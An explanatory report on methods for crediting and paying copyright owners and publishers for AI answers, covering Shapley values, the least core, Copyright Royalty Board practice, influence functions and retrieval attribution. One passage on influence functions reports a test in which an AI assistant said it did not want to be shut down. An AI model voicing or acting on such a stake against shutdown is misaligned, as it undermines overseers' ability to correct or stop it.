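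Their players are copyright owners. For every combination of owners, the developer trains a model on those owners' works and measures how likely that model would be to produce the same output as the real one. The value of the combination is the logarithm of that probability, compared with a baseline model that might have learned only from works in the public domain:

v(S) = log [ probability of the output under the model trained with S ÷ probability under the baseline model ]

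With logarithms to base two, the value is the number of times the answer's likelihood doubles. Suppose the newspaper's archive makes an answer eight times as likely, which is three doublings. A rival's archive makes it four times as likely, or two doublings, and both archives together make it 16 times as likely, or four doublings. If the newspaper comes first, it adds three and the rival adds one. If the rival comes first, each adds two. Averaging over the two orders gives the newspaper a Shapley value of 2.5 and the rival 1.5, so from a dollar of royalties they get 62.5 cents and 37.5 cents. The developer would keep part of the revenue before this division to cover the cost of training.

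Wang and colleagues tested the formula on small cases. They trained an image model on paintings by other artists, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The highest share went to the artist whose style the output most resembled. For text, they used a language model with 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and treated five collections of text as the owners' works. When the target was the abstract of a medical paper, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a related collection of full papers also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive value. The records of the European Parliament, many of them in other languages, had a negative value because they made the model less likely to write the abstract.

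The royalty formula replaces negative values with zero and then scales the rest to add up to the whole payment. When the image model produced something unrelated to the owners' work, the formula gave them all nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues regard this as a good result because no owner gets an undue share, but it means that four artists who contributed almost nothing would still divide the entire royalty. A developer could avoid this by paying less when the total contribution is small, though owners would then depend on the developer's estimate of the total as well as of their shares.

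The tests used at most five owners, which make 32 combinations. With 1,000 publishers, the number of combinations would have about 300 digits. According to the paper, the method should work best with a handful of owners who each have a large effect on the model, and a very small source would get a tiny share that might be mostly noise. The regional newspaper is such a source, because its archive would be a tiny part of the trillions of words in a large model's training data. The framework also assumes that owners are honest. An owner could pad a collection with AI-generated pictures, or with pictures that belong to nobody, and perhaps earn more.

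Later methods are designed to avoid the retraining. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues mention, estimates the values during a single training run. It uses additivity, which allows a text's contributions to separate training steps to be added together. The result describes the actual training run, which suits a royalty on an existing model. However, it only estimates what a text contributed to that run and doesn't directly test what the model would have been without the text.

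Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, describe a shortcut for image models. Developers often fine-tune these models with small add-on sets of parameters, known as LoRA modules. A developer can train one module for each collection and approximate any combination by adding the modules' parameters together. Ten collections need ten rounds of training, rather than one for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. The approximation is accurate only to the extent that the combined modules behave like a model trained on the collections together, and it doesn't account for what the base model learned before fine-tuning.

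### MaxShapley and retrieved pages

Retrieved pages are easier to handle, since the company can take a page away without training anything. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, go further and avoid writing new answers at all. Their method has four steps:

1. An AI model breaks the finished answer into key points.
2. The model scores how well each page supports each point, from 0 for no support to 1 for complete support.
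3. For each point, a set of pages is worth its best score, as in the example of the newspaper and the blog.
4. A short calculation finds the exact Shapley values for each point, and the method adds them up, weighting each point by its importance.

The calculation is fast because, as with the duplicate page, it only has to sort the pages by score and split each stretch of the scale equally among the pages that reach it. An answer with three points and 30 pages requires 90 scores, one for each page on each point, instead of generating about a billion new answers.

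Suppose the chatbot's answer also tells the parent how to reduce exposure to lead, and on this point the newspaper scores 0.2 and the blog 0.8. The newspaper's value for the point is 0.1 and the blog's is 0.7. If the two points count equally, the newspaper's final value is 0.35 and the blog's is 0.5. If the first point counts for three-quarters of the answer, the newspaper's final value is higher, at 0.475 to the blog's 0.4. Patel and colleagues gave all points equal weight in their tests, but a parent would probably care more about whether the water is safe.

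The tests used 295 questions from three public datasets, with six candidate pages per question. Two people relabelled the relevant pages because the original labels contained errors. Patel and colleagues compared the top-ranked pages with the labelled ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages on both lists by the number on either. If people marked two pages as relevant and the method ranked one of them and one irrelevant page at the top, the index would be one-third. MaxShapley averaged above 0.85 and used less than 6% of the tokens needed for the full Shapley calculation. On one dataset, KernelSHAP used at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement.

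The agreement was lower elsewhere. On one dataset's full set of 2,417 questions, some of which required combining facts across up to five steps, the average was described as above 0.70. In smaller tests with 30 questions from each dataset, the averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, and leaving out a prompt that removes repeated key points changed them by 0.02 to 0.13. Placing the relevant pages first also raised one model's score by 0.12, so the researchers shuffled the pages before every call.

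Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence for a payment rule, because a publisher's payment depends on the size of its share, and the Jaccard index measures only whether the method found the right pages. A division of 90% and 10% would score the same as one of 55% and 45%. Patel and colleagues also compared the order of the pages with the order from the full Shapley calculation and found strong agreement on two datasets and moderate agreement on the third, but this comparison also ignores the size of the shares.

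The full calculation is a doubtful standard anyway, because it relies on an AI judge to grade an answer for every set of pages. In one case, two answers both called Connie May Fowler a memoirist and named the same two memoirs. The judge gave them mean scores of 0.3 and 1.0, and repeated those scores in ten runs. The answer that scored 0.3 drew on four relevant pages and used the phrase "was definitely a memoirist". The answer that scored 1.0 drew on the same kind of material plus an irrelevant page. In a Shapley calculation, that irrelevant page would appear to have added 0.7, more than twice what the blog got for reporting the lead results.

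This single pair of answers doesn't show how often such errors happen, but it shows that a judge can be consistently wrong and that running it again would not reveal the mistake. MaxShapley avoids this error because it never grades a rewritten answer. Patel and colleagues found that it matched the human labels better than the full calculation did on two of the three datasets. But it still depends on an AI model to choose the key points and score the pages, and the researchers leave its resistance to deliberate manipulation for future research.

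### The least core

Shapley values can leave a group of sources with less than it could have produced alone. In the example, the newspaper's article would have supported an answer worth 0.9 by itself, but the newspaper gets 0.6. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, think this is the wrong kind of fairness for a business that wants its sources to stay. They prefer the least core, which looks at every possible group and makes the largest shortfall as small as it can be. In symbols, it finds shares u that add up to the total value, and the smallest number ε for which

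sum of u(i) for the members of S ≥ v(S) − ε, for every group S

If ε is zero, no group could do better by leaving with its pages. For the newspaper and the blog, the least core happens to give the same result as Shapley. Alone, the newspaper is worth 0.9 and the blog 0.6, or 1.5 in all, but there is only 0.9 to divide. Each gets 0.3 less than it is worth alone, so the newspaper gets 0.6 and the blog 0.3.

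The two rules differ more when one page is indispensable. Suppose the parent's answer needs both the newspaper's test results and the legal limit for lead, and two government pages each give the limit. The answer is worth 1 with the newspaper and either government page, and nothing otherwise. Under Shapley's rule, the newspaper gets two-thirds and each government page gets one-sixth. Under the least core, the newspaper gets everything. If either government page received a cent, the newspaper and the other page would together be paid less than 1, even though those two could produce the full answer without it.

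That result would appeal to the newspaper, which did the work nobody else had done. But the least core doesn't protect against copying. If the newspaper duplicates its page in the first example, the least core gives its two pages 0.4 each and the blog 0.1. The newspaper's total rises to 0.8, compared with 0.7 under Shapley's rule.

It can also be very sensitive to mistakes in the estimated values. Harris and colleagues prove that the estimated shortfall can't be wrong by more than the largest error for any single group, so it is accurate when all the errors are small. But when answers are scored only as right or wrong, a judge that is almost always correct can still cause a large error. In an example adapted from theirs, the first ten of 20 pages are together enough to answer the question, and the other ten are useless. The judge wrongly scores any group that contains all ten useless pages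 as enough. This misjudges only about one in a thousand of the million possible groups, but it changes the smallest possible shortfall from zero to one-half and sends half of the money to the useless pages. Shapley's rule would make the same mistake here, because the judge's scores make the two halves interchangeable.

Like Shapley values, the least core requires a condition for each of the 2^m groups. In 2021 Tom Yan and Ariel Procaccia proposed checking a random sample of groups. Harris and colleagues instead start with a few groups, find a division that meets their conditions, add any group that this division underpays, and repeat until they find none. On questions with 32 documents, this matched the random method with about 2,200 calls to an AI model instead of 8,192. When a model suggested which groups to check, the search typically took 64 to 145 calls, though groups were often underpaid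 by more.

The divisions were still rough. Random sampling gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents. Model-guided searches rarely did this, but some versions gave nothing to as many as 47% of the documents that contained the full answer. On one dataset, the typical shortfall was about 0.64 for both random sampling and its replacement, which uses less computation. This means that some groups of documents that could answer the question alone received only about a third of the answer's value. Some shortfall is unavoidable when several documents each contain the whole answer, because they can't all be paid its full value.

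The least core's main advantage, that it discourages groups from leaving, also depends on whether they can leave, as publishers in a voluntary pool can. If an AI company can use a newspaper's article anyway, the newspaper can't gain leverage by threatening to leave, so the company doesn't need a division designed to prevent that.

### Shapley values at the Copyright Royalty Board

The US Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges, sets the fees for several compulsory licences and has already used Shapley values to divide real money. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Board first endorsed them in 2015, when it had about $1 million in cable television royalties left to split between two claimants. Economists then began to submit Shapley calculations in a much larger case, about what streaming services such as Spotify should pay for the songs they play. (Services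 negotiate separately with record companies for the recordings.)

The economists treated streaming services, record companies and the owners of songs as players who together produce the revenue from streaming. Their method first let each player recover its costs and then divided what was left. They disagreed about the details, and the Copyright Royalty Board took figures from several of them. These figures gave ranges of 11.8% to 18.3% of a service's revenue and 19.3% to 33.6% of what the service pays for recordings, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020). The Board chose 15.1% and 26.2%. Its *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2019) phased these rates in by 2022 and required services to pay whichever amount was higher.

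For a service with $100 million in revenue, the first range runs from $11.8 million to $18.3 million. The economists were analyzing the same industry, and the Board had held a five-week hearing with 37 witnesses and more than 1,100 exhibits. An AI company that divides five cents among six pages will not have comparable evidence.

The streaming services appealed. The D.C. Circuit found nothing wrong with combining the experts' analyses, but it threw out the rates because the Board had not warned the services about the new structure or properly explained why it rejected an earlier settlement as a guide. The Board kept the 15.1% rate in its first decision after the appeal, according to a statement from the music publishers' association in REDEF's *Songwriters’ Streaming Royalties Have Been Determined (Finally)*.

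The Cato Institute wants the Board to stop using Shapley values. It objects first that the split depends heavily on how the players are counted. If a painter, a decorator and a furniture maker are all needed to renovate a flat, and the work adds $120 to its value, each gets $40. If an estate agent's help is also necessary, each of the four gets $30. If the painter is then counted as a team of three, all of them necessary, each of the six gets $20, and the painters together get half the money. In the streaming case, the economists disagreed over whether to treat copyright owners as one player or several. One of them, Leslie Marx, merged all the streaming services into a single player to balance the power of the record companies. The Cato Institute calls the size of that adjustment completely arbitrary.

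The same choice arises with AI answers. The newspaper and the blog divided the whole 0.9 because the AI company wasn't a player. If the company is a player and no answer exists without it, it gets 0.55, the newspaper 0.25 and the blog 0.1. That gives the company 61%, whereas ProRata keeps half and Perplexity said it would keep 20% of Comet Plus. Shi and colleagues would add more players, including the developer of the base model, the person who fine-tuned it and the user who wrote the prompt. An economist working for an AI company and one working for publishers could choose different players, both calculate the Shapley values correctly, and arrive at very different payments.

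The Cato Institute also denies that Shapley values predict what a market would pay. It uses an example with one left glove and two right gloves, where a pair is worth $1. Shapley's rule gives the owner of the left glove two-thirds of a dollar and each of the others one-sixth. In a real market, the owners of the right gloves would undercut each other, one would make a sale and the other would get nothing. (The least core gives the whole dollar to the left glove, which is close to the result of that price war.)

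This objection is strong against economists who told the Board that Shapley values show what a free market would do, but weaker against people who want to pay sources fairly because they think the market doesn't. When the Board set these rates, the law told it to consider a fair return for owners and the relative contribution of each side. For cases that began after October 2018, Congress replaced those aims with the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on, so the objection should matter more now.

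Two other criticisms apply more directly to AI answers. First, Shapley values are calculated for a fixed set of works and players, so they don't account for how people will react to the payments, even though copyright is meant to influence that reaction. Second, a Shapley division makes sense only if every player receives its share. The Board could set what services paid for songs, but record companies could still charge more for recordings, which would change the division. An AI company would have the same problem if it calculated the newspaper's fair share of an answer but paid only the 100 publishers in its programme.

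### What the value function decides

The four axioms make Shapley's rule fair in a limited sense. The rule divides the total without waste or favouritism once people have agreed on the players and on what every set of them is worth. Most disagreement about payment is about those two inputs. The table shows how the newspaper's and the blog's shares change with the value function, while their scores stay at 0.9 and 0.6.

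| What a set of pages is worth | Newspaper | Blog |
|---|---|---|
| Its best score | 67% | 33% |
| Its best score, plus half credit for each extra page that supports the point | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| The sum of its scores | 60% | 40% |
| Its best score, but the blog counts only if the newspaper did its investigation | 100% | 0% |

The second row adds credit for corroboration, as Patel and colleagues suggest. A parent has good reason to feel more certain if a second laboratory finds the same amount of lead. But the blog only repeated the newspaper's figures, so the extra credit would reward a confirmation that never happened. Patel and colleagues warn about this and suggest grouping copies and rewrites before paying for agreement.

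MaxShapley measures how well the remaining pages would support the answer if the newspaper's page were missing from the chatbot's search results. The blog's page would still be there, so the newspaper is partly replaceable. The last row instead assumes that the newspaper never tested the water. In that case the blog post wouldn't exist either, so the newspaper would deserve all of the credit. An AI company can automate the first calculation, but the second requires knowing where each page's facts came from.

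The choice of measure can also give credit that nobody intended. Shi and colleagues valued contributions to AI images by their similarity to the finished picture, and found that even an unrelated image earned some credit because it had some similarity. They corrected this by dividing the credit of weak contributors in small groups by 101, a number they chose after comparing the results with people's judgements. The correction may give sensible results for their images, but it is a human decision about who deserves to be paid and does not follow from the axioms.

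None of the value functions in the table includes the $15,000 that the investigation cost. The Copyright Royalty Board's economists let each player recover its costs before dividing the rest. An AI company could do something similar, but it would need the newspaper's accounts, and the five cents from one parent's question would cover very little of the $15,000. Without such a step, the symmetry axiom requires equal pay for pages that support an answer equally well, whatever they cost to produce.

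## Tracing an answer to training data with influence functions

A chatbot can answer the parent's question without fetching any pages, using only what training left in its parameters. The AI company then has no short list of pages to divide a payment among, because every text in the training data had some effect on the model. Retraining the model without one text would show that text's effect, but it would cost far too much. Influence functions avoid retraining by using the finished model to estimate how an answer would change if one text had counted for slightly less in training.

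### The formula

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets out the derivation.

Every text has a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the text badly. Training looks for the parameters, written θ, that make the average loss over all N texts as low as possible. At that minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. If the developer gives one text, z, a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves slightly, and the slope there must again be zero:

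slope of the average loss + ε × ∇L(z) = 0

∇L(z), the gradient of the text's loss, lists how much that loss would change if each parameter rose a little. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × (change in θ per unit of ε) + ∇L(z) = 0

and therefore

change in θ per unit of ε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The Hessian, H, is a table of the second derivatives of the average loss, which show how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces a text's effect in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters that way would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

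A text in the training data already has a weight of 1/N, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N. The last step is to multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of the answer's loss:

influence score = (1/N) × ∇L(answer) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. A positive score means the answer's loss would rise without the text, so the text made the answer more likely.

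Take a model with one parameter. Ten articles in its training data each give a figure for lead in the town's water, in parts per billion, and θ is the figure the model predicts. If each article's loss is the squared difference between its figure and θ, the best θ is the average, which is 6. The newspaper's figure was 15, so its gradient is 2 × (6 − 15) = −18. An answer of 10 has a loss of 16 and a gradient of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8. The Hessian is 2. The newspaper's score is

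1/10 × (−8) × 1/2 × (−18) = 7.2

The formula predicts that without the newspaper's article, the loss would rise from 16 to 23.2. Retraining on the other nine articles gives θ = 5 and a loss of 25. The estimate has the right sign but is a little low, because the formula approximates a curved loss with a straight line. An article that gave a figure of 2 would score −3.2, since it pulled the model away from 10.

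### Making it work on a language model

This derivation does not fit neural networks well, because many parameter settings may suit the training data equally well and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. Grosse and colleagues explain that the formula, slightly adjusted, then approximates a more local change, in which the finished model fits one text better while its parameters and other outputs stay close to where they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats a score as the model's response to extra weight on a text, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. A royalty for training is normally supposed to reflect what the model would have been without the text, so the formula measures something slightly different from what matters for payment.

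The Hessian is also enormous, with a billion rows and a billion columns for a model with a billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing it down by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient in small repeated steps. Accurate results could take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as calculating a gradient, and the process had to be repeated for every answer. Before the 2023 study, the largest model anyone had analysed this way was an image model with 300 million parameters.

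Grosse and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with about three million. They left out the attention layers, which a model uses to relate words to each other.

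They still needed the gradient of every training text they wanted to score. For each answer, covering the whole training set would have cost as much as training the model, which they estimated at millions of dollars. They therefore either searched only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, or scored dozens of answers in one pass over a sample of at least ten million texts.

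*TRAK* (2023) shortens the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix. A gradient of 300 million numbers might become 1,024 numbers, each a random mixture of the originals. Products between gradients stay roughly the same, and the curvature matrix shrinks to 1,024 rows and columns. The full random matrix would take up more than a terabyte, so the software generates it in blocks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that shortening the gradients too much can make influential texts impossible to tell from irrelevant ones.

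A company can save these short gradients and reuse them for every later answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this for a model with eight billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data, or 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, keeps 65,536 numbers per passage, which takes about 48 terabytes in total at two bytes per number. If the passages were of similar length, the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would need around 4,500 terabytes, which a large AI company could store. *Influcoder* (2026) tries to avoid calculating gradients for the whole collection by training a small model to imitate the influence rankings.

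### Tests against retraining

To test a method, researchers remove a random set of texts, retrain the model and record how much the loss on an answer changes. They repeat this with other sets, then rank the sets by the measured change and by the change predicted from the method's scores. The correlation between the two rankings, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 if they match exactly and close to 0 if the method is no better than guessing.

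Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did without an approximate Hessian. Their method works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how a small change in a text's weight would have affected the later steps and, through them, the answer. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, the correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the straight-line estimate gets worse further from the original training set.

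Reaching this accuracy takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each answer. A company that sampled 1,000 answers would need as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this total by measuring well-chosen combinations of answers in each backward pass and estimating each answer's scores from those measurements. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

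Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model tests covered only fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small models that learned arithmetic from scratch, and it failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. Nearly 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed this, but the resulting scores predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. MAGIC was accurate over stretches of 100 steps.

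| Test | MAGIC | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 1% of data removed (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B fine-tuning, 1% removed (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.97 | About 0 |
| Full training of an 86-million-parameter model (Lee and colleagues) | 0.17 to 0.22 | Not compared |
| 100-step stretches of training, 152 million parameters (Lee and colleagues) | 0.86 to 0.99 | About 0 |

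The methods that can cover a whole training set therefore do not predict the results of retraining well. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain their models, which would have taken far too much computation. They checked EK-FAC against the local change that the formula approximates, so its good results on that test are little help in judging whether a royalty based on it would be right.

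### Influential texts and texts that state the fact

These methods can still reveal broad patterns in what a model draws on. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on the answers they studied was uneven but spread across a great many texts. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence on an answer. Few texts had an influence above 0.1, the level at which adding another copy of the text would make the answer about 10% more likely.

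The most influential kind of text also changed with the size of the model. In one test, an AI assistant said that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts merely contained words such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's crew says goodbye to a computer named Hal. The novelist would therefore have a claim only on the larger model's answer.

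*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) scored a sample of five million training documents by their influence on how two models from the AI company Cohere answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Some of the missing answers may have been in training documents outside the sample. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared near the top of the ranking, even when it was in the sample. The influential documents for these questions showed how to do the same kind of problem, often in computer code, and one document tended to help with many questions.

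This suggests that a royalty for mathematical answers would go to people who explain methods, which seems fair. The results for facts make it harder to design a fair royalty. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search, on facts such as which country Carleton College is in. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model. To measure that effect, the researchers trained the model for one more step on each passage and checked how much likelier the right answer became. Many influential passages only gave the model more exposure to a name or a type of answer. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models, so the difference may be smaller in a commercial chatbot.

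The number of candidate texts also matters. On this task, TRAK did reasonably well at picking the right sentence from about 300 others. When Chang and colleagues expanded the pool to 19.6 million, it almost never ranked the right one near the top.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported certain facts. They examined 261 facts that only the first model had learned, for which the removed sentences must have mattered. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

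Some of this influence is probably real, because sentences about Paris alone are far more common than sentences about Paris and France, and they may teach a model which names are likely answers. But 22% of the top sentences had no proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a standard adjustment that scales every gradient to the same length. The adjustment stops texts with very large gradients from dominating but gives too much weight to a name in a very short text. Their models were small and facts were hard to isolate, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

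In the example of the investigation into lead at the school, an influence score might give credit to reports of the school's sports results, because they made its name familiar, and very little to the article with the test results. Word order could also affect payment. Grosse and colleagues found that a text's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the question and answer. An article that named the school before giving its lead level could therefore earn money, while one that gave the level first could earn almost none.

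Whether this is a mistake depends on what the payment is for. A company that wants to pay for whatever shaped its model might accept it, but a parent who wants to check the answer needs the article with the test results. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the people affected will have to negotiate over conflicting aims like these, because no single form of attribution will suit them all.

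### Royalties for AI-generated music

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to turning influence scores into royalties. It proposes a version of YouTube's Content ID for AI music, which would estimate how much each training piece contributed to a generated piece and multiply that estimate by the generated piece's earnings.

Deng and colleagues tested the idea on two models that write music as sequences of notes. They trained one on 5,000 classical piano pieces and fine-tuned the other on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs. TRAK's scores correlated with the results of retraining at 0.30 for the piano pieces and 0.37 for the pop songs. LoGra, another method that shortens gradients, reached 0.35 and 0.41. They conclude that royalties based on influence are feasible. A correlation of 0.41 is far better than guessing, but it leaves most of the variation in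 the real effects unexplained, and musicians might not accept a royalty with that much error.

Copyright disputes usually depend on whether two pieces sound alike. Deng and colleagues tried three computer measures of musical similarity, and none had a correlation above 0.07 with the results of retraining the model. The few most influential pieces did also score high on similarity. A listening study, in which people rated pairs of pieces from 1 to 5, showed much the same pattern. Some pieces that sounded like the generated music seemed to have made the model less likely to generate it.

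Other pieces had a strong influence without sounding similar. When the researchers removed these "hidden influencers" and retrained the model, it assigned a generated piece a lower probability than when they removed pieces at random. This is the study's best evidence for paying by influence, because a royalty based on similarity would have paid the musicians who made those pieces nothing.

The platform must still choose how to divide the money, and the same scores can produce very different payments. Suppose the 500 generated pop pieces earn $100,000 in royalties. If the platform pays only the most influential training piece for each generated piece, the top 1% of training pieces receive $59,600. If the 500 most influential pieces share equally each time, the top 1% receive $2,600. If the shares of those 500 shrink with rank, the top 1% receive $10,800.

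Some companies already offer such services to the music industry. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse among those that promise to track influence inside a model. LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide use a simpler rule and pay owners according to how much of the training data each supplied. That rule needs no influence scores, but it rewards owners for adding more music even if the music doesn't improve the model.

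### Turning scores into payments

Influence scores, unlike Shapley values, do not provide a total for a payment rule to divide. In the lead example, the ten articles' scores add up to zero. This is true of any model trained to the minimum of its loss, because the gradients of all the training texts cancel out at that point.

A company could set negative scores to zero and scale up the rest, but this could turn random variation into income. Suppose half of an archive's 1,000 articles score +1 and the other half −1, while a smaller archive has 500 articles that all score +1. The two archives would earn the same under this rule, although the larger one's scores add up to zero. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data, worked examples and simple sums appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful texts, and their average score was close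 to zero.

Scores also change when a developer repeats the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the texts. In Lee and colleagues' tests, rankings of the same texts from different runs had a correlation of at most 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom would reply that a score should describe one particular model, and that MAGIC can do this because it fixes every random choice. That is reasonable for a royalty on the model that earned the money, but the newspaper could still lose most of this income when the company trained a replacement on the same articles.

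Copies cause a different problem. If 50 websites repeat the lead results and one is removed, the model can still learn the same thing from the other 49. Each may score close to zero, even though removing all 50 would change the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues note that measuring texts one at a time tends to miss the combined effects of a group. The newspaper could therefore earn less from its investigation the more widely other sites repeated it.

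Finally, the newspaper cannot calculate influence scores itself, because they require the model's parameters and the training texts. MAGIC also requires a record of the training run. Deng and colleagues argue that regulators would have to require access to the model, because nobody can judge from the output alone which works influenced it.

Grouping texts by owner would solve some of these problems. Random errors in thousands of scores partly cancel out when a company adds them up, and Lee and colleagues found that patterns for whole types of text did repeat from run to run. They also continued training with each type removed. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. But those groups were formats, such as worked examples and computer code, and each made up a large part of the arithmetic data.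 A newspaper's archive mixes many kinds of writing and would be a tiny part of a commercial training set. Grouping by owner also wouldn't help when copies of a text belong to 50 different owners.

Another reply is to score only a sample of answers and let an auditor check the scores. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a month, scoring 10,000 of them would be enough to estimate the shares of large publishers, but it could easily miss a newspaper whose articles matter to a handful of answers. The auditor could restart training from a saved point, leave out some texts for 100 steps, and see whether the scores predicted the result. Lee and colleagues' short tests suggest that this could work, at least for texts used in those steps. The check would detect a method that was no better than guessing. A larger sample would not correct a consistent bias, such as the one towards very short texts.

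A fixed fee becomes more attractive as the scores get noisier. A publisher paid by a noisy score risks being underpaid by chance, and has little assurance that better articles will earn more. An AI company could instead pay a set amount for each archive it trains on, and pay by contribution only for answers where it knows which pages the model received.

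## Crediting the pages an answer retrieved

When a chatbot fetches pages before it answers a question, the AI company has a short list of candidates for payment. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a median of eight cited pages per overview across 7,583 AI Overviews, whereas even a small language model learns from millions of texts. The company can log which pages the model received and when, and it can remove a page and rerun the model within seconds to see how the answer changes. Many of the pages are also recent, so the money can reach a newsroom that is still deciding what to investigate next. For these reasons, most current schemes pay for retrieval.

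Some answers have no list of retrieved pages. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. In 15.6% of cases the logs contained no page visits, so a scheme that pays for retrieval would have paid nobody.

### Counting fetches and citations

If the chatbot fetches the newspaper's article (page A) and the local blog's account of the same tests (page B) once each, paying by fetch count gives both publishers the same amount, even if the answer uses only one of the pages. The main advantage of this method is that each publisher can compare the payment with its own server log.

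Under a citation count, the company pays only for pages that the answer links to. If the answer links to both pages and the company has nine cents to share, each gets 4.5 cents, although A supports the answer's one point much better than B does (0.9 against 0.6). Shapley's rule gave them six cents and three. The company could also count links sentence by sentence. If A's link follows three sentences and B's follows two, they get 5.4 cents and 3.6 cents, but this is better only if the model puts each link after the sentences that its page supports.

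Citation counts may also favour outlets that are already prominent. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems' citations of news sites were more concentrated than visits to the same sites. Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared AI Overviews with ordinary search results. Five sites accounted for 47% of the links in search results but only 20% of the citations in AI Overviews. Their comparison covered all kinds of sites, including video and social media, so both findings could be right. The first finding is more relevant to a newspaper that now earns its money from visits.

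### Removing a page

A page's leave-one-out value is a more direct measure. In the lead example, it is 0.3 for A and zero for B. The company could pay the newspaper three cents and keep the other six, or scale the payment up to the full nine.

The calculation is fairly cheap. Six pages require seven answers, one using all the pages and six that each leave out a different page, instead of the 64 needed for exact Shapley values. At the earlier price of a tenth of a cent per set, the calculation costs 0.7 cents instead of 6.4.

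Its main weakness, as Patel and colleagues point out, is that it gives too little credit to evidence that appears twice. Suppose another site has an exact copy of the newspaper's article and the chatbot retrieves both. Removing either copy changes nothing, because the other remains. All three pages then score zero, and scaling up the scores still produces no payment.

Regenerated answers vary in wording even when the pages stay the same. Researchers often avoid this problem by keeping the original answer and calculating how likely the model would be to write it without a given page. *AttriBoT* (2024) further reduces the computation needed, partly by substituting a smaller model, though smaller substitutes reproduced the original model's results less faithfully.

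Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many pieces of text at once. Their method has four steps:

1. The software splits the retrieved text into sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them and calculates the probability, p, that the model would write the original answer from the rest.
3. It repeats this with other random selections and converts each probability to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is easier to fit.
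4. It finds a weight for each sentence so that adding up the weights of the remaining sentences predicts the result. The weight is the sentence's score.

The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals.

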